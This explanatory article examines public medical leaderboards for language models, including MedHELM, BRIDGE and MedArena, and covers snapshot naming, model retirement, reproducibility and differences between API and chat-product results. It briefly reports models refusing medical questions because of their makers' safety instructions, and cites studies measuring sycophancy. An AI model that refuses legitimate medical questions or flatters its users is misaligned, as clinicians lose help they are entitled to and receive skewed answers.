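# Public leaderboards for language models in medicine: model versions, API access and reproducibility

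## What a medical leaderboard ranks, and what a rank is taken to mean

A medical leaderboard is a public table that ranks large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by their scores on a stated set of medical tests. Universities and companies publish these tables online and add new models as they come out. The tests range from answering licensing-exam questions to drafting clinic notes and assigning billing codes.

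A hospital that wants help with such work can choose among dozens of models and has no time to try them all, so it can easily treat the ranking as advice. The people who run the boards encourage this to some extent. *BRIDGE* (2025), a board for clinical text from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, aims to help researchers and clinicians "make informed decisions". *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal paper on Stanford University's board, raises the prospect of "evidence-based selection" of medical AI systems. For *Evaluating AI in context* (2025), whose headline asks which model is best for real health care needs, Armitage interviewed one of MedHELM's makers, Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care. Shah said that MedHELM does not approve models or guarantee any level of accuracy, but helps people pick a model to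 start building from.

### From one question to a table row

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), a post from the university's institute for human-centered AI, includes a single test item that makes the process easy to follow. It comes from MedCalc-Bench, a public dataset of clinical arithmetic and one of the benchmarks in MedHELM. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.)

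The model receives a note about a 70-year-old man, followed by the prompt "What is the patient's HAS-BLED score?" HAS-BLED is a checklist doctors use to estimate the risk of major bleeding in people on blood thinners. The man has poorly controlled blood pressure, 172/114 at a recent visit. His INR, a blood test of how fast he clots, keeps going out of range, and some years ago he bled badly enough to need a transfusion. He drinks no alcohol, takes no aspirin or anti-inflammatory drugs, and has a healthy liver. The reference answer is 4, with one point each for his blood pressure, unstable INR, age and earlier bleed. Grading is by exact match, so 4 scores one and any other answer scores zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4, and Qwen-2.5-7B-instruct, a much smaller model from Alibaba, answered 3.

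This step discards much of the information about why an answer was wrong. Qwen gets a zero whether it overlooked the man's age or guessed, and GPT-4o gets a zero whether or not it counted the right four things.

The average of the ones and zeros is the model's score on that benchmark. The Stanford team used up to 1,000 items from each benchmark, so on a benchmark with 1,000 items, the item about the man with the bleeding risk accounts for a tenth of a percentage point. MedHELM then turns benchmark scores into a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against the other models on the board. The journal paper covers nine models and 37 benchmarks, which gives each model 8 × 37 = 296 comparisons, and GPT-4o (2024-05-13) has a win rate of 0.58. One patient note can change that win rate only if it moves GPT-4o above or below another model on MedCalc-Bench as a whole, and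 the change is then about a third of a percentage point.

A score's evaluation record is everything that determines the score. It includes the snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model, here the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024) and the access route (a programming interface, a chat product, a clinical tool or a local copy). It also includes the hosting, settings, prompt, test items, grader and date.

According to CRFM's *MedHELM*, the user guide from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, someone who adds a benchmark writes a prompt template, a spreadsheet with one row per item, and a configuration file that sets a length limit and lists metrics, the first of which is used on the leaderboard. A separate "run entry" names the model and its deployment, the particular hosted copy to query. The guide's yes/no demonstration limits the answer to one token (a word or piece of a word) and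 grades by exact match, so a model that opens with "Based on the note" gets a zero, even if the rest of its answer would have been correct. Raising the limit may change a model's score without changing its name in the table.

### The main kinds of board

Boards differ mostly in what they give a model to do and in who grades the result.

The oldest kind of medical leaderboard uses exam questions. Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) ranks models by accuracy on short-answer sets, mainly multiple-choice questions from sources such as the US licensing exam and Indian medical entrance exams. These are easy to grade, but the best models now score about 99% on MedQA, the US set, so it does little to distinguish them.

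A second group mixes clinical tasks. MedHELM's 121 tasks, which 29 clinicians reviewed, range from diagnosis to scheduling. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembles 30 open benchmarks and tests 61 models on them. BRIDGE has 87 tasks built on real clinical text in nine languages, and by April 2026 it listed 107 models.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, the model continues a conversation with a patient or clinician, and a grader checks the reply against a rubric of criteria that physicians wrote. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians' own use. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its score adjusted for length, because longer replies can sway an automated grader.

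*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site with no answer key, where clinicians enter their own questions, see replies from two randomly chosen models and vote for the one they prefer.

A model's rank can change greatly from one leaderboard to another, so calling one "the best model in medicine" means little without naming the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rating of twelve models on MedArena in November 2025, but tied for third of nine in the MedHELM paper. Both results may be correct, since the two leaderboards compared different sets of models, and clinicians who explained their MedArena votes mentioned depth and detail more often than accuracy. Rankings also vary within a single leaderboard. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 and Claude trade places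 from one benchmark to the next on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard.

### Reliability and validity

Readers can doubt a score's reliability (whether it would come out the same again) or its validity (whether it supports the conclusion somebody draws from it). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which looks at how consistently graders score AI systems, holds that a test must be scored consistently and must also measure what it claims to measure, and treats these as separate requirements.

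In the psychological theory that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of test scores. The concept is difficult partly because people speak of a "valid test", as if validity were settled once for each test. A high MedQA score may be decent evidence that a model can recall textbook medicine, but it is poor evidence that the model can safely triage patients in an emergency department.

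Alaa and colleagues propose matching exam vignettes with the records of similar real patients, then checking whether a model's accuracy on the vignettes predicts its accuracy on the records. In pilot experiments with hospital data, they found significant validity gaps in popular medical benchmarks.

Examiners refined the licensing exam over decades by observing how human candidates later performed as doctors, but nobody has shown that its scores distinguish between language models in the same way.

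A score can also be repeatable but wrong. Cortico, a company that makes clinical software, runs a board that tests whether a model flags synthetic patients who need prompt attention without flagging the others. The answer key came from a dataset that gave every patient with a given condition the same severity. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, clinical advisors who read the models' answers found that the key often disagreed with other references. Cortico's team then compared the penalised answers with the literature and judged about two-thirds of them safe. That figure is rough, since the team had help from AI models, some of which are on the board. Recomputing the original scores would not have revealed the problem, because the same answer key would have produced the same table.

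People use "reproducible" for three checks that involve very different amounts of work:

- Re-scoring means recomputing a table from stored outputs. It needs no access to the models. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, for instance, has right-or-wrong grades for 13 models on 1,000 exam questions, enough for anyone to recompute the 13 averages. To dispute a grade, a checker also needs the answer behind it.
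- Re-running means querying the same models again. The checker needs the test items, and the provider must still offer the models. Anyone can re-run the public part of MedHELM, but its private hospital data stay with the organisations that hold them.
- Replication means testing the same claim with new items or a new team. Someone who doubts that GPT-4o beats Qwen at clinical arithmetic could write fresh patient notes and try both.

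Re-scoring catches arithmetic errors, and re-running tests reliability. Replication with new items comes closest to measuring what a hospital cares about, which is how the model performs on patients who are not in the test set.

### A forecast about first place

On 11 February 2026 the drug and diagnostics company Roche asked the public to predict which organization's model would lead the MedHELM leaderboard on 29 May. The question, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), appeared on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open as part of the *Roche AI Challenge 2026* (2026), a set of questions about near-term progress in AI. Early forecasters gave OpenAI an 82% chance of being first on that date. Roche evidently treated first place on MedHELM as a sign of who is ahead in medical AI, though this doesn't show that it buys models by their rank.

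The forecasting question needed an exact rule for settling its outcome. It would be settled by the "Mean win rate" column on the "Accuracy" tab of the MedHELM leaderboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern on 29 May. If models from different organizations tied, the win rate on the "Efficiency" tab would decide. If MedHELM changed how it presented its data, further instructions would follow.

On 5 February, two OpenAI models led the ranking, GPT-5 (2025-08-07) with 0.703 and o4-mini (2025-04-16) with 0.697. About eight months earlier, Roche had asked the same question in Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), when DeepSeek's R1 led OpenAI's o3-mini by 0.663 to 0.641. That question closed in DeepSeek's favour on 30 September 2025. In the MedHELM paper, however, R1 and o3-mini tie at 0.66 on win rate, and o3-mini leads on average score, 0.77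 to 0.75. A forecaster who looked at a different table or column could therefore have named a different winner.

Roche specified precisely which cell to read, but a hospital also has to ask how the number in that cell was produced and whether it is relevant to the hospital's own work.

### From "A ranks above B" to "use A"

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes how the psychologist Michael Kane broke the use of a test score into four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision. Each inference needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends this approach to machine learning and writes the decision as a separate rule that somebody applies to the scores.

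Even a sound ranking only shows how models compare with each other. Google's gemma-4-31B-it ranked first on a BRIDGE table from spring 2026 with an average score of 46.74 out of 100. That average combines several metrics, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers, but it does show that the top-ranked model isn't necessarily good enough. *MDIA* makes the same reservation about HealthBench and similar benchmarks, calling them technical proxies rather than tools for clinical validation.

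For the comparison itself, "model A ranks above model B, so use A" rests on four premises, which a reader can check as questions:

1. Did the board test A and B under the same conditions? Shah told Armitage that some models look worse than they are because their makers' safety instructions stop them from answering medical questions. Performance improves when a user removes those limits, so a low rank may come from a setting.
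2. Is the difference real? GPT-5's lead over o4-mini in February 2026 was 0.006. On Cortico's board Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 73.5, but the statistics do not separate it from four other models.
3. Does the board test the task at hand? Wu and colleagues found that only a third of the questions clinicians brought to MedArena resembled the factual recall that exam boards measure.
4. Is the model on the board the model at the bedside? MedHELM's published row for GPT-4o belongs to the snapshot of May 2024. The BRIDGE row says "gpt-4o-0806", which is the August one. A hospital whose contract just says "GPT-4o" could be getting either of them, or something later.

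## Finding out exactly which model version was tested

MedHELM tested the May snapshot of GPT-4o, and BRIDGE tested the August one. OpenAI also offered a third, dated 20 November 2024. Software that requested plain "gpt-4o" got the August snapshot, according to a table that a developer posted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A hospital whose software did this was therefore using the version that BRIDGE tested.

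### How providers name their models

A family name such as GPT-4o or Claude can cover several snapshots, sizes and products, so someone checking a result can't re-run the test from that name alone.

An alias is a model name that software can call, but the provider chooses which version it refers to and can change that version at any time. For instance, a forum reply in *Gemini 1.5 flash retirement date* explains that Google's alias gemini-1.5-flash refers to the latest stable version. An unchanged script can therefore call different models when it is run twice, a month apart. Some aliases, such as OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest, make it obvious from the name that the version can change.

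A snapshot name is supposed to always refer to the same version of a model. OpenAI usually puts a date at the end (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), Anthropic writes the date without hyphens (claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022), and Google has numbered its releases (gemini-1.5-pro-001, then 002). Several newer names, such as claude-haiku-5-5 and gpt-6-luna, have no date, and readers have to check the provider's documentation to find out whether they are snapshot names.

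A provider may quickly withdraw a model with "preview" in its name. In *Deprecations*, a list of the models it is retiring, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks.

Open-weight models can be identified more precisely. Their developers usually publish them in an online repository, where each saved state has a commit hash, a long string that the software computes from the contents. Changing any file produces a new hash. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on breast cancer records and gives the repository and exact commit hash for each one, so anyone with the hardware can download the same files.

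With a closed model, outsiders must rely on the provider's assurance that the snapshot has not changed. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, warn that a provider may silently update a model's weights or redirect requests while the name stays the same. A dated name is still far better than an undated one, because anyone checking the result at least knows which version to request.

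### Tracing a row to one snapshot

1. Copy the name exactly as the board prints it and look for a date, release number or hash. MedHELM's "GPT-4o (2024-05-13)" has one. "Gemini 2.0 Flash", in the same table, does not.
2. If the row has only a family name, look for the string that the board's software sent to the provider. On MedHELM this is in the run entry. Elsewhere it may be in a configuration file or a paper's supplement.
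3. Look up that string on the provider's list of versions or retirements to see whether it is an alias. OpenAI often prints the two kinds of name side by side, as with gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4.
4. For an alias, find the date of the run and then an archived copy of the provider's page from about that time. The current page only helps with where the alias leads now.
5. Compare the run date with the snapshot's release and retirement dates. If the run falls outside them, either the label or the date is wrong.
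6. Write down the host. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, but Google's *Partner model deprecations* gave existing customers on Google Cloud until 23 August.

Providers' lists of retired models can be confusing. When OpenAI announced a large batch of retirements in April 2026, a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* noted that the email named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so customers had to assume that both would be retired. OpenAI's list later showed the two together. The same list gives two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, one in March 2026 and one in October.

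Some leaderboard rows can't be traced to an exact model version. This is likely if the testers picked "GPT-4" from a menu in a chat product, called an alias without recording when, or used a consumer product such as Microsoft Copilot, whose makers publish no version history. A date that matches no known release also suggests that the row can't be traced. For such a row, the leaderboard can print only the product name and the dates of testing, and the score applies to whatever the provider was serving on those dates.

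### How much results differ between versions

*On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Reese, Danis and colleagues, 2024) used the same prompts to ask two snapshots of GPT-4 for possible diagnoses, based on the opening presentations from 75 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 5 July 2023, gpt-4-0314 included the right diagnosis in 29 cases (38.7%), and on 29 August, gpt-4-0613 included it in 19 (25.3%).

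With only 75 cases, a drop of ten diagnoses could be due to chance. Suppose the two runs had used separate sets of cases. The pooled success rate is 48/150, or 0.32, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.32 × 0.68 × 2/75), or about 0.076. The observed gap of 0.133 is 1.75 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in twelve.

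Both versions were run on the same cases, so a paired test is the right one. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one version solved and the other missed. The published totals show that gpt-4-0613 solved ten fewer cases than its predecessor, but not how many cases the two disagreed on. If gpt-4-0613 missed ten cases that its predecessor had solved and gained none, p is about 0.002. At the other extreme, if the two versions solved no case in common, with 29 lost and 19 gained, p is about 0.19. Reese and colleagues posted prompts and outputs for the cases on the public archive Zenodo, so anyone who wanted to pair the results could start there.

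The comparison has other weaknesses. Elsewhere in the paper, the same version with the same type of prompt gets 16 cases right instead of 19, and the team did not measure how much GPT-4's answers vary from run to run. The two runs were also eight weeks apart because the team believed, apparently mistakenly, that the API served only the newest version. An older copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that in June 2023 the company had promised to keep gpt-4-0314 until June 2024 at the earliest, so the team could have queried both snapshots on the same day.

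In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large changes in GPT-4's behaviour between its March and June versions, including a steep fall in accuracy at recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without its capability declining. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was much good at telling the two apart.

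Something similar may have happened when Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) tested two releases of Claude 3.5 on the 2,665 questions in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*. The release they label "October" scored 75.2 and the one they label "July" scored 69.7, a gap far larger than the stated margins of error of about 0.7 each. The October release's lead came entirely from 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions translated from PubMedQA, an English set based on research abstracts, on which it scored 50.3 and the July release 33.1. On the other 1,665 questions, which cover medical exams, emergency medicine and general practice, the July release had the higher weighted average, 91.7 to 90.1.

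Moëll and colleagues consider the translated set the least reliable part of their benchmark. Most of its correct answers are "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" gains points. A hospital that upgraded because of the overall score would be relying on this set.

Anthropic's *Release Notes* list two snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June and 22 October 2024. The label "July" matches neither, and the abstract of the Swedish paper places the October release in 2023. A reader can only guess which snapshot each label refers to.

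An overall score can also stay level while the errors underneath it change. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (2025), Shi, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 read transcripts of calls with heart patients in a Chinese trial and decide, among other things, whether each patient had died, gone into hospital or had surgery. They repeated the test at three dates on 321 recordings from one hospital:

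| Date of test | Agreement with reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" cases that the model caught, and specificity is the share of true "no" cases that it correctly marked "no". By April 2025, agreement had almost returned to its starting level, but GPT-4 was missing about twice as many real events as in September 2023 and raising far fewer false alarms. That change matters a lot in a trial that uses a model to screen for deaths and hospital stays.

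Shi and colleagues identify the model at all three dates only as GPT-4, so nobody can link the change to particular snapshots. They do date the other models in their study, but one date appears to be wrong. "GPT-3.5-turbo (2025_01_25)" looks like gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which OpenAI released in January 2024. OpenAI's early snapshot names gave a month and day without a year, which makes this kind of mistake easy.

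Repeat tests in chat products are even harder to interpret. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT the same 51 multiple-choice questions on three occasions. It got 46 right on the first day, 47 on day 15 and 43 on day 180. Between the last two rounds, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so ten answers changed although the score fell by four. The team asked each question once per round, so some of those ten answers might have changed even if the model version had not.

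A larger repeat test found that scores rose instead. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024, selecting "GPT-4" in the menu each time. With answer options, the number correct rose from 168 to 179 (p = 0.027). Without them, it rose from 130 to 156, yet the paper reports this larger gain as non-significant (p = 1.00).

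That p-value can't be right. A McNemar p-value of 1.00 means that gains and losses are equal or nearly equal, and here gains exceeded losses by 26. ChatGPT got 61 questions wrong in the first round and 35 in the second, so it gained at most 61 and lost at most 35. Even then, p would be about 0.011. The paper's separate results for diagnosis, investigation, knowledge, management and pharmacology allow a better estimate. Their p-values fit a total of 40 questions gained and 14 lost, which gives p of about 0.0005. The improvement without answer options is therefore the stronger of the two findings.

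Baskaran and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model update, chance or some other change on OpenAI's side caused the difference between the two rounds. Web browsing was on in both rounds, and the questions came from a public website, so ChatGPT may also have had more chances to find the answers by late 2024.

A test to isolate the effect of the version would query both snapshots through the same API on the same day, with identical items and settings, and repeat each question several times. None of these five medical studies reports doing all of that. They provide good evidence that scores under one model name can move by several points in either direction, but weak evidence about how much of that movement comes from the version. A leaderboard should therefore list a new snapshot as a new model, with no scores until it has been tested.

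### How long a tested version stays available

Such comparisons are possible only while someone still serves both snapshots. Wolfrath and colleagues measured how often models used in biomedical research become unavailable. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for original research from 2022 onwards that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used a GPT-4o program to extract the model names from the abstracts, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models.

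This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. Commercial models made up 77.7% of mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The other 10.1% were products with no trackable version. OpenAI's models alone accounted for 65.7%, so its schedule for retiring models affects most of this literature.

Much of a model's life has passed by the time a paper gets through peer review. In 3,715 mentions (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication or had already passed. In 256 (2.9%), the paper came out after the model had been retired. The share was much higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 57 of its 172 papers appearing after its retirement. Among models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

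Several things limit these figures:

- The program read only abstracts. A paper may give the exact snapshot in its methods section, so the study can't show how well researchers report versions. It also dropped papers whose abstracts said just "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are probably among the hardest to trace.
- The corpus counts disagree. The study's abstract has 61,077 PubMed abstracts and its results section 65,955. The search ends in March 2026 in one place and July in another. The yearly counts stop at the first quarter of 2026 and add up to exactly 8,931, so March is probably right and the total looks sound.
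- Two people checked the program's work on 50 papers and found it 96.2% accurate. Most of the errors were models that it had missed.
- The team assigned retirement dates by model name, and snapshots with the same name can retire at different times. All GPT-4 papers get the date 23 October 2026, but gpt-4-0314, the version that did better in the diagnosis test, went on 26 March.

The reliance on model names matters most for GPT-4o, which the study lists as active with no retirement date, although its May 2024 snapshot already had one. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the August and November snapshots and GPT-4o mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. The study's table has 1,426 papers that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. If all of them came out less than two years before their model's retirement, the share at risk would rise from 41.6% to about 58%. Some came out earlier, so the updated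 figure is between the two.

The study has this problem itself. Its extraction program ran on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of the snapshots that OpenAI is withdrawing in January. The team used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, which may have a different withdrawal schedule.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that journals require exact version strings, as some reporting checklists already do. For work that has to stay reproducible for years, they advise using open-weight models and archiving the weights with the paper. A leaderboard that followed this advice would leave out closed models, which are often the ones hospitals are thinking of buying.

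### Which of MedHELM's nine models can anyone still call?

The MedHELM paper is a good test case because it gives a date for most of the models it lists. *Nature Medicine* accepted it on 24 November 2025 and published it online on 20 January 2026. The table below shows which of its nine models an outsider could use on publication day and on 5 December 2026, either through the maker's own API (for closed models) or by downloading the weights (for open-weight models).

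| Row in the MedHELM paper | 20 January 2026 | 5 December 2026 | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes (open weights) | Yes (open weights) | None for the weights |
| o3-mini (2025-01-31) | Yes | No | 23 October 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20241022) | No | No | October 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (20250219) | Existing customers only | No | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4o (2024-05-13) | Yes | No | 23 October 2026 |
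| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | No | 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024-07-18) | Yes | Yes | 14 January 2027 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct (70B) | Yes (open weights) | Yes (open weights) | None for the weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) | No | No | By 24 September 2025 |

Most of the dates come from the vendors. OpenAI announced the retirement of o3-mini and the May GPT-4o in April 2026, three months after the paper appeared. The "No" for December is based on the scheduled date and the fact that neither model is on OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

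Anthropic's notes of August 2025 set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retirement for 22 October, while Wolfrath and colleagues give 28 October. Both dates are before the paper's acceptance. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 28 October 2025 and retired it the following February, according to its *Model deprecations*. By Anthropic's definition, a deprecated model is closed to new customers, so a research group without an existing account could not have checked the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row even on publication day.

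The MedHELM row for Gemini 2.0 Flash has no release number, so its date is the one Google's *Model versions* gives for gemini-2.0-flash-001. An older Google page, *Model versions and lifecycle*, lists only release 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro among its legacy models, with retirement on 24 September 2025, so release 001 had evidently gone by then.

Seven of the nine models were available in some form at publication, and three are available now. From 14 January 2027, only DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 will be left. Anyone can keep these two models forever, but the paper's table gives no snapshot or commit hash for either, so readers can't tell from it which exact version was tested. The table also doesn't identify the exact version of one other model.

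The paper recommends Claude 3.5 Sonnet to hospitals with limited resources as a good balance of cost and performance, but Anthropic had stopped serving the model about three months before the paper was published. The live leaderboard has a similar problem. Of the two models that led it in February 2026, o4-mini was due to shut down on 23 October, and GPT-5 (2025-08-07) is due to shut down on 11 December.

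When a provider retires a model, a hospital that uses it will usually look at the replacement the provider suggests. For GPT-4o mini, OpenAI suggests gpt-6-luna, but the MedHELM paper has no results for that model. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests through both models before switching, which they can do only while the old one is still available. Anyone who wants to repeat MedHELM's tests of GPT-4o mini also has to do so before it is withdrawn. The paper estimates that running all 37 benchmarks costs at most $805, but outsiders can get at most 23 of them because the other 14 are private.

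## Whether the test went through an API, a chat product or a clinical tool

ChatGPT and OpenAI's API may give different answers to the same question even when both use the same model snapshot. OpenAI adds instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT, and the makers of clinical tools add more. Boards like MedHELM query models through an API, so their scores don't reflect the effects of these additions.

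### What each route adds to the model

A tester using an API writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The tester also decides whether the model can search the web and, for many models, sets the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. In a chat product, the company makes most of these decisions. It may also let the model draw on earlier conversations, filter inputs and outputs, and use different variants of the model for different accounts.

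Clinical tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI usually search guidelines and journal articles first, and a model then writes an answer based on the results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers at which an API and a chat product can differ. The table below covers the main ones and adds a column for clinical tools.

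| Layer | API | Chat product | Clinical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tester writes it | Hidden | Hidden |
| Search | Off unless the tester adds it | Usually has a switch | Built in, with sources the maker chooses |
| Memory | Only what the tester sends | User can turn off the visible features | Depends on the product |
| Temperature | Tester can often set it | Hidden | Hidden |
| Model version | Tester requests a snapshot | Label on the screen | Often undisclosed |
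| Routing and account tier | Tester names the model but can't see the provider's servers | Tester picks the tier but can't see how the company routes the account | Hidden |
| Filters | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden |

### How much the route changes a score

Wang and colleagues at Stanford measured the combined effect of these layers. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They matched each one to the closest API model they could find from documentation and the names on screen. The matches are approximate because companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window, so part of any gap between chat and API results may come from slight differences between the models.

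None of the nine benchmarks was medical. Six are general tests of science, maths, reasoning and knowledge, and the team ran a shortened, 858-item version of them. The other three cover social bias, expert-level facts and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. In the fact test, 33 of the 200 questions are about health.

Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, the team's software entered every prompt into a fresh chat five times and sent it to the API five times. For each item, the software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one route. The team turned off memory and search where they could. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they added a request not to use it. They graded answers from both routes the same way.

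Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat products (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat products.

These averages combine very different results. Claude Haiku scored 28.4 points higher through the API than in the chat window on the sycophancy test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher in the chat window on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The average gap across the eight benchmarks other than the sycophancy test is about 2.4 points. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice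 questions that is the closest of the nine benchmarks to a medical exam, the average gap is 1.6 points.

Wang and colleagues compare the effect of using the API or chat with the effect of a new model version. Through the API, the average absolute difference between the scores of GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant was 4.5 points. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap between API and chat scores averaged 5.0 points. But this gap was larger than the difference between versions on only four of the nine benchmarks, and WinoGrande and the sycophancy test account for more than half of the 5.0-point average.

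The ranking of the systems changed too. The team compared the API and chat rankings on each benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.52. On the fact test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96, and only two neighbouring systems swapped places. On MMLU, where nearly all scores were between 92% and 96%, it was 0.11, and GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from second through the API to sixth in the chat window. With scores that close, two batches of API runs would probably have produced somewhat different rankings too, so the route doesn't explain all of the change.

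The team first tried to reproduce the chat product's results through the API by adding system prompts that people had published as copies of the companies' hidden ones. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's (95.4% agreement, against 94.8%), but it did not close the accuracy gap. The paper reports that the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 gaps in its results table gives 3.8 before and 4.2 after, so the paper must have calculated its figures differently, but the prompts didn't help on either calculation. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in the chat window and 88.3% through the API without the copied prompt, but 63.0% with it.

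The team then varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two benchmarks, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant change. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons. The gaps on both benchmarks were already fairly small, so these trials can't rule out that settings matter on a test like the sycophancy one.

The audit is good evidence that an API score can't be used as the score of the chat product, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap is on medical questions, or even which score is higher, particularly since many people use these products with search turned on.

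In a study closer to health care, whether the chat or API version behaved better varied by model. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the API version behaved slightly better.

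Kirgis and colleagues also saw one API endpoint reverse its behaviour within two months. They used the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest. The Stanford team queried both routes at the same time. When testers don't do this, differences between the routes may partly be due to the different test dates.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures potential harm in medical advice on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. In the July 2026 version, the team entered a subset of the cases into several clinical products by hand. Where they also had API results for a product, the results from manual entry were lower. They ran the manual tests in April and May and the API tests in May and June, so the difference may partly reflect improvements to the products between tests.

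### Medical studies that use the chat window

Many medical researchers type their questions into a chat product and can record little about the model that answered. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 through their public websites to test what a clinician would use. They report the labels on the screen and say they could not see the build, the routing or the hidden instructions. An earlier draft said the temperature was 0, but they removed this because nothing in their records could confirm it.

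ChatGPT answered 480 of the 500 multiple-choice questions correctly, Gemini 475 and DeepSeek 470. The highest and lowest scores differ by 2 percentage points, less than the average gap between access routes in the Stanford audit, so the three models could easily rank in a different order if tested through an API.

For *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) entered 3,000 queries by hand into five websites during one month. They logged the date and the displayed model name for each query, but had no access to build numbers or temperature. They asked each question only once under each condition.

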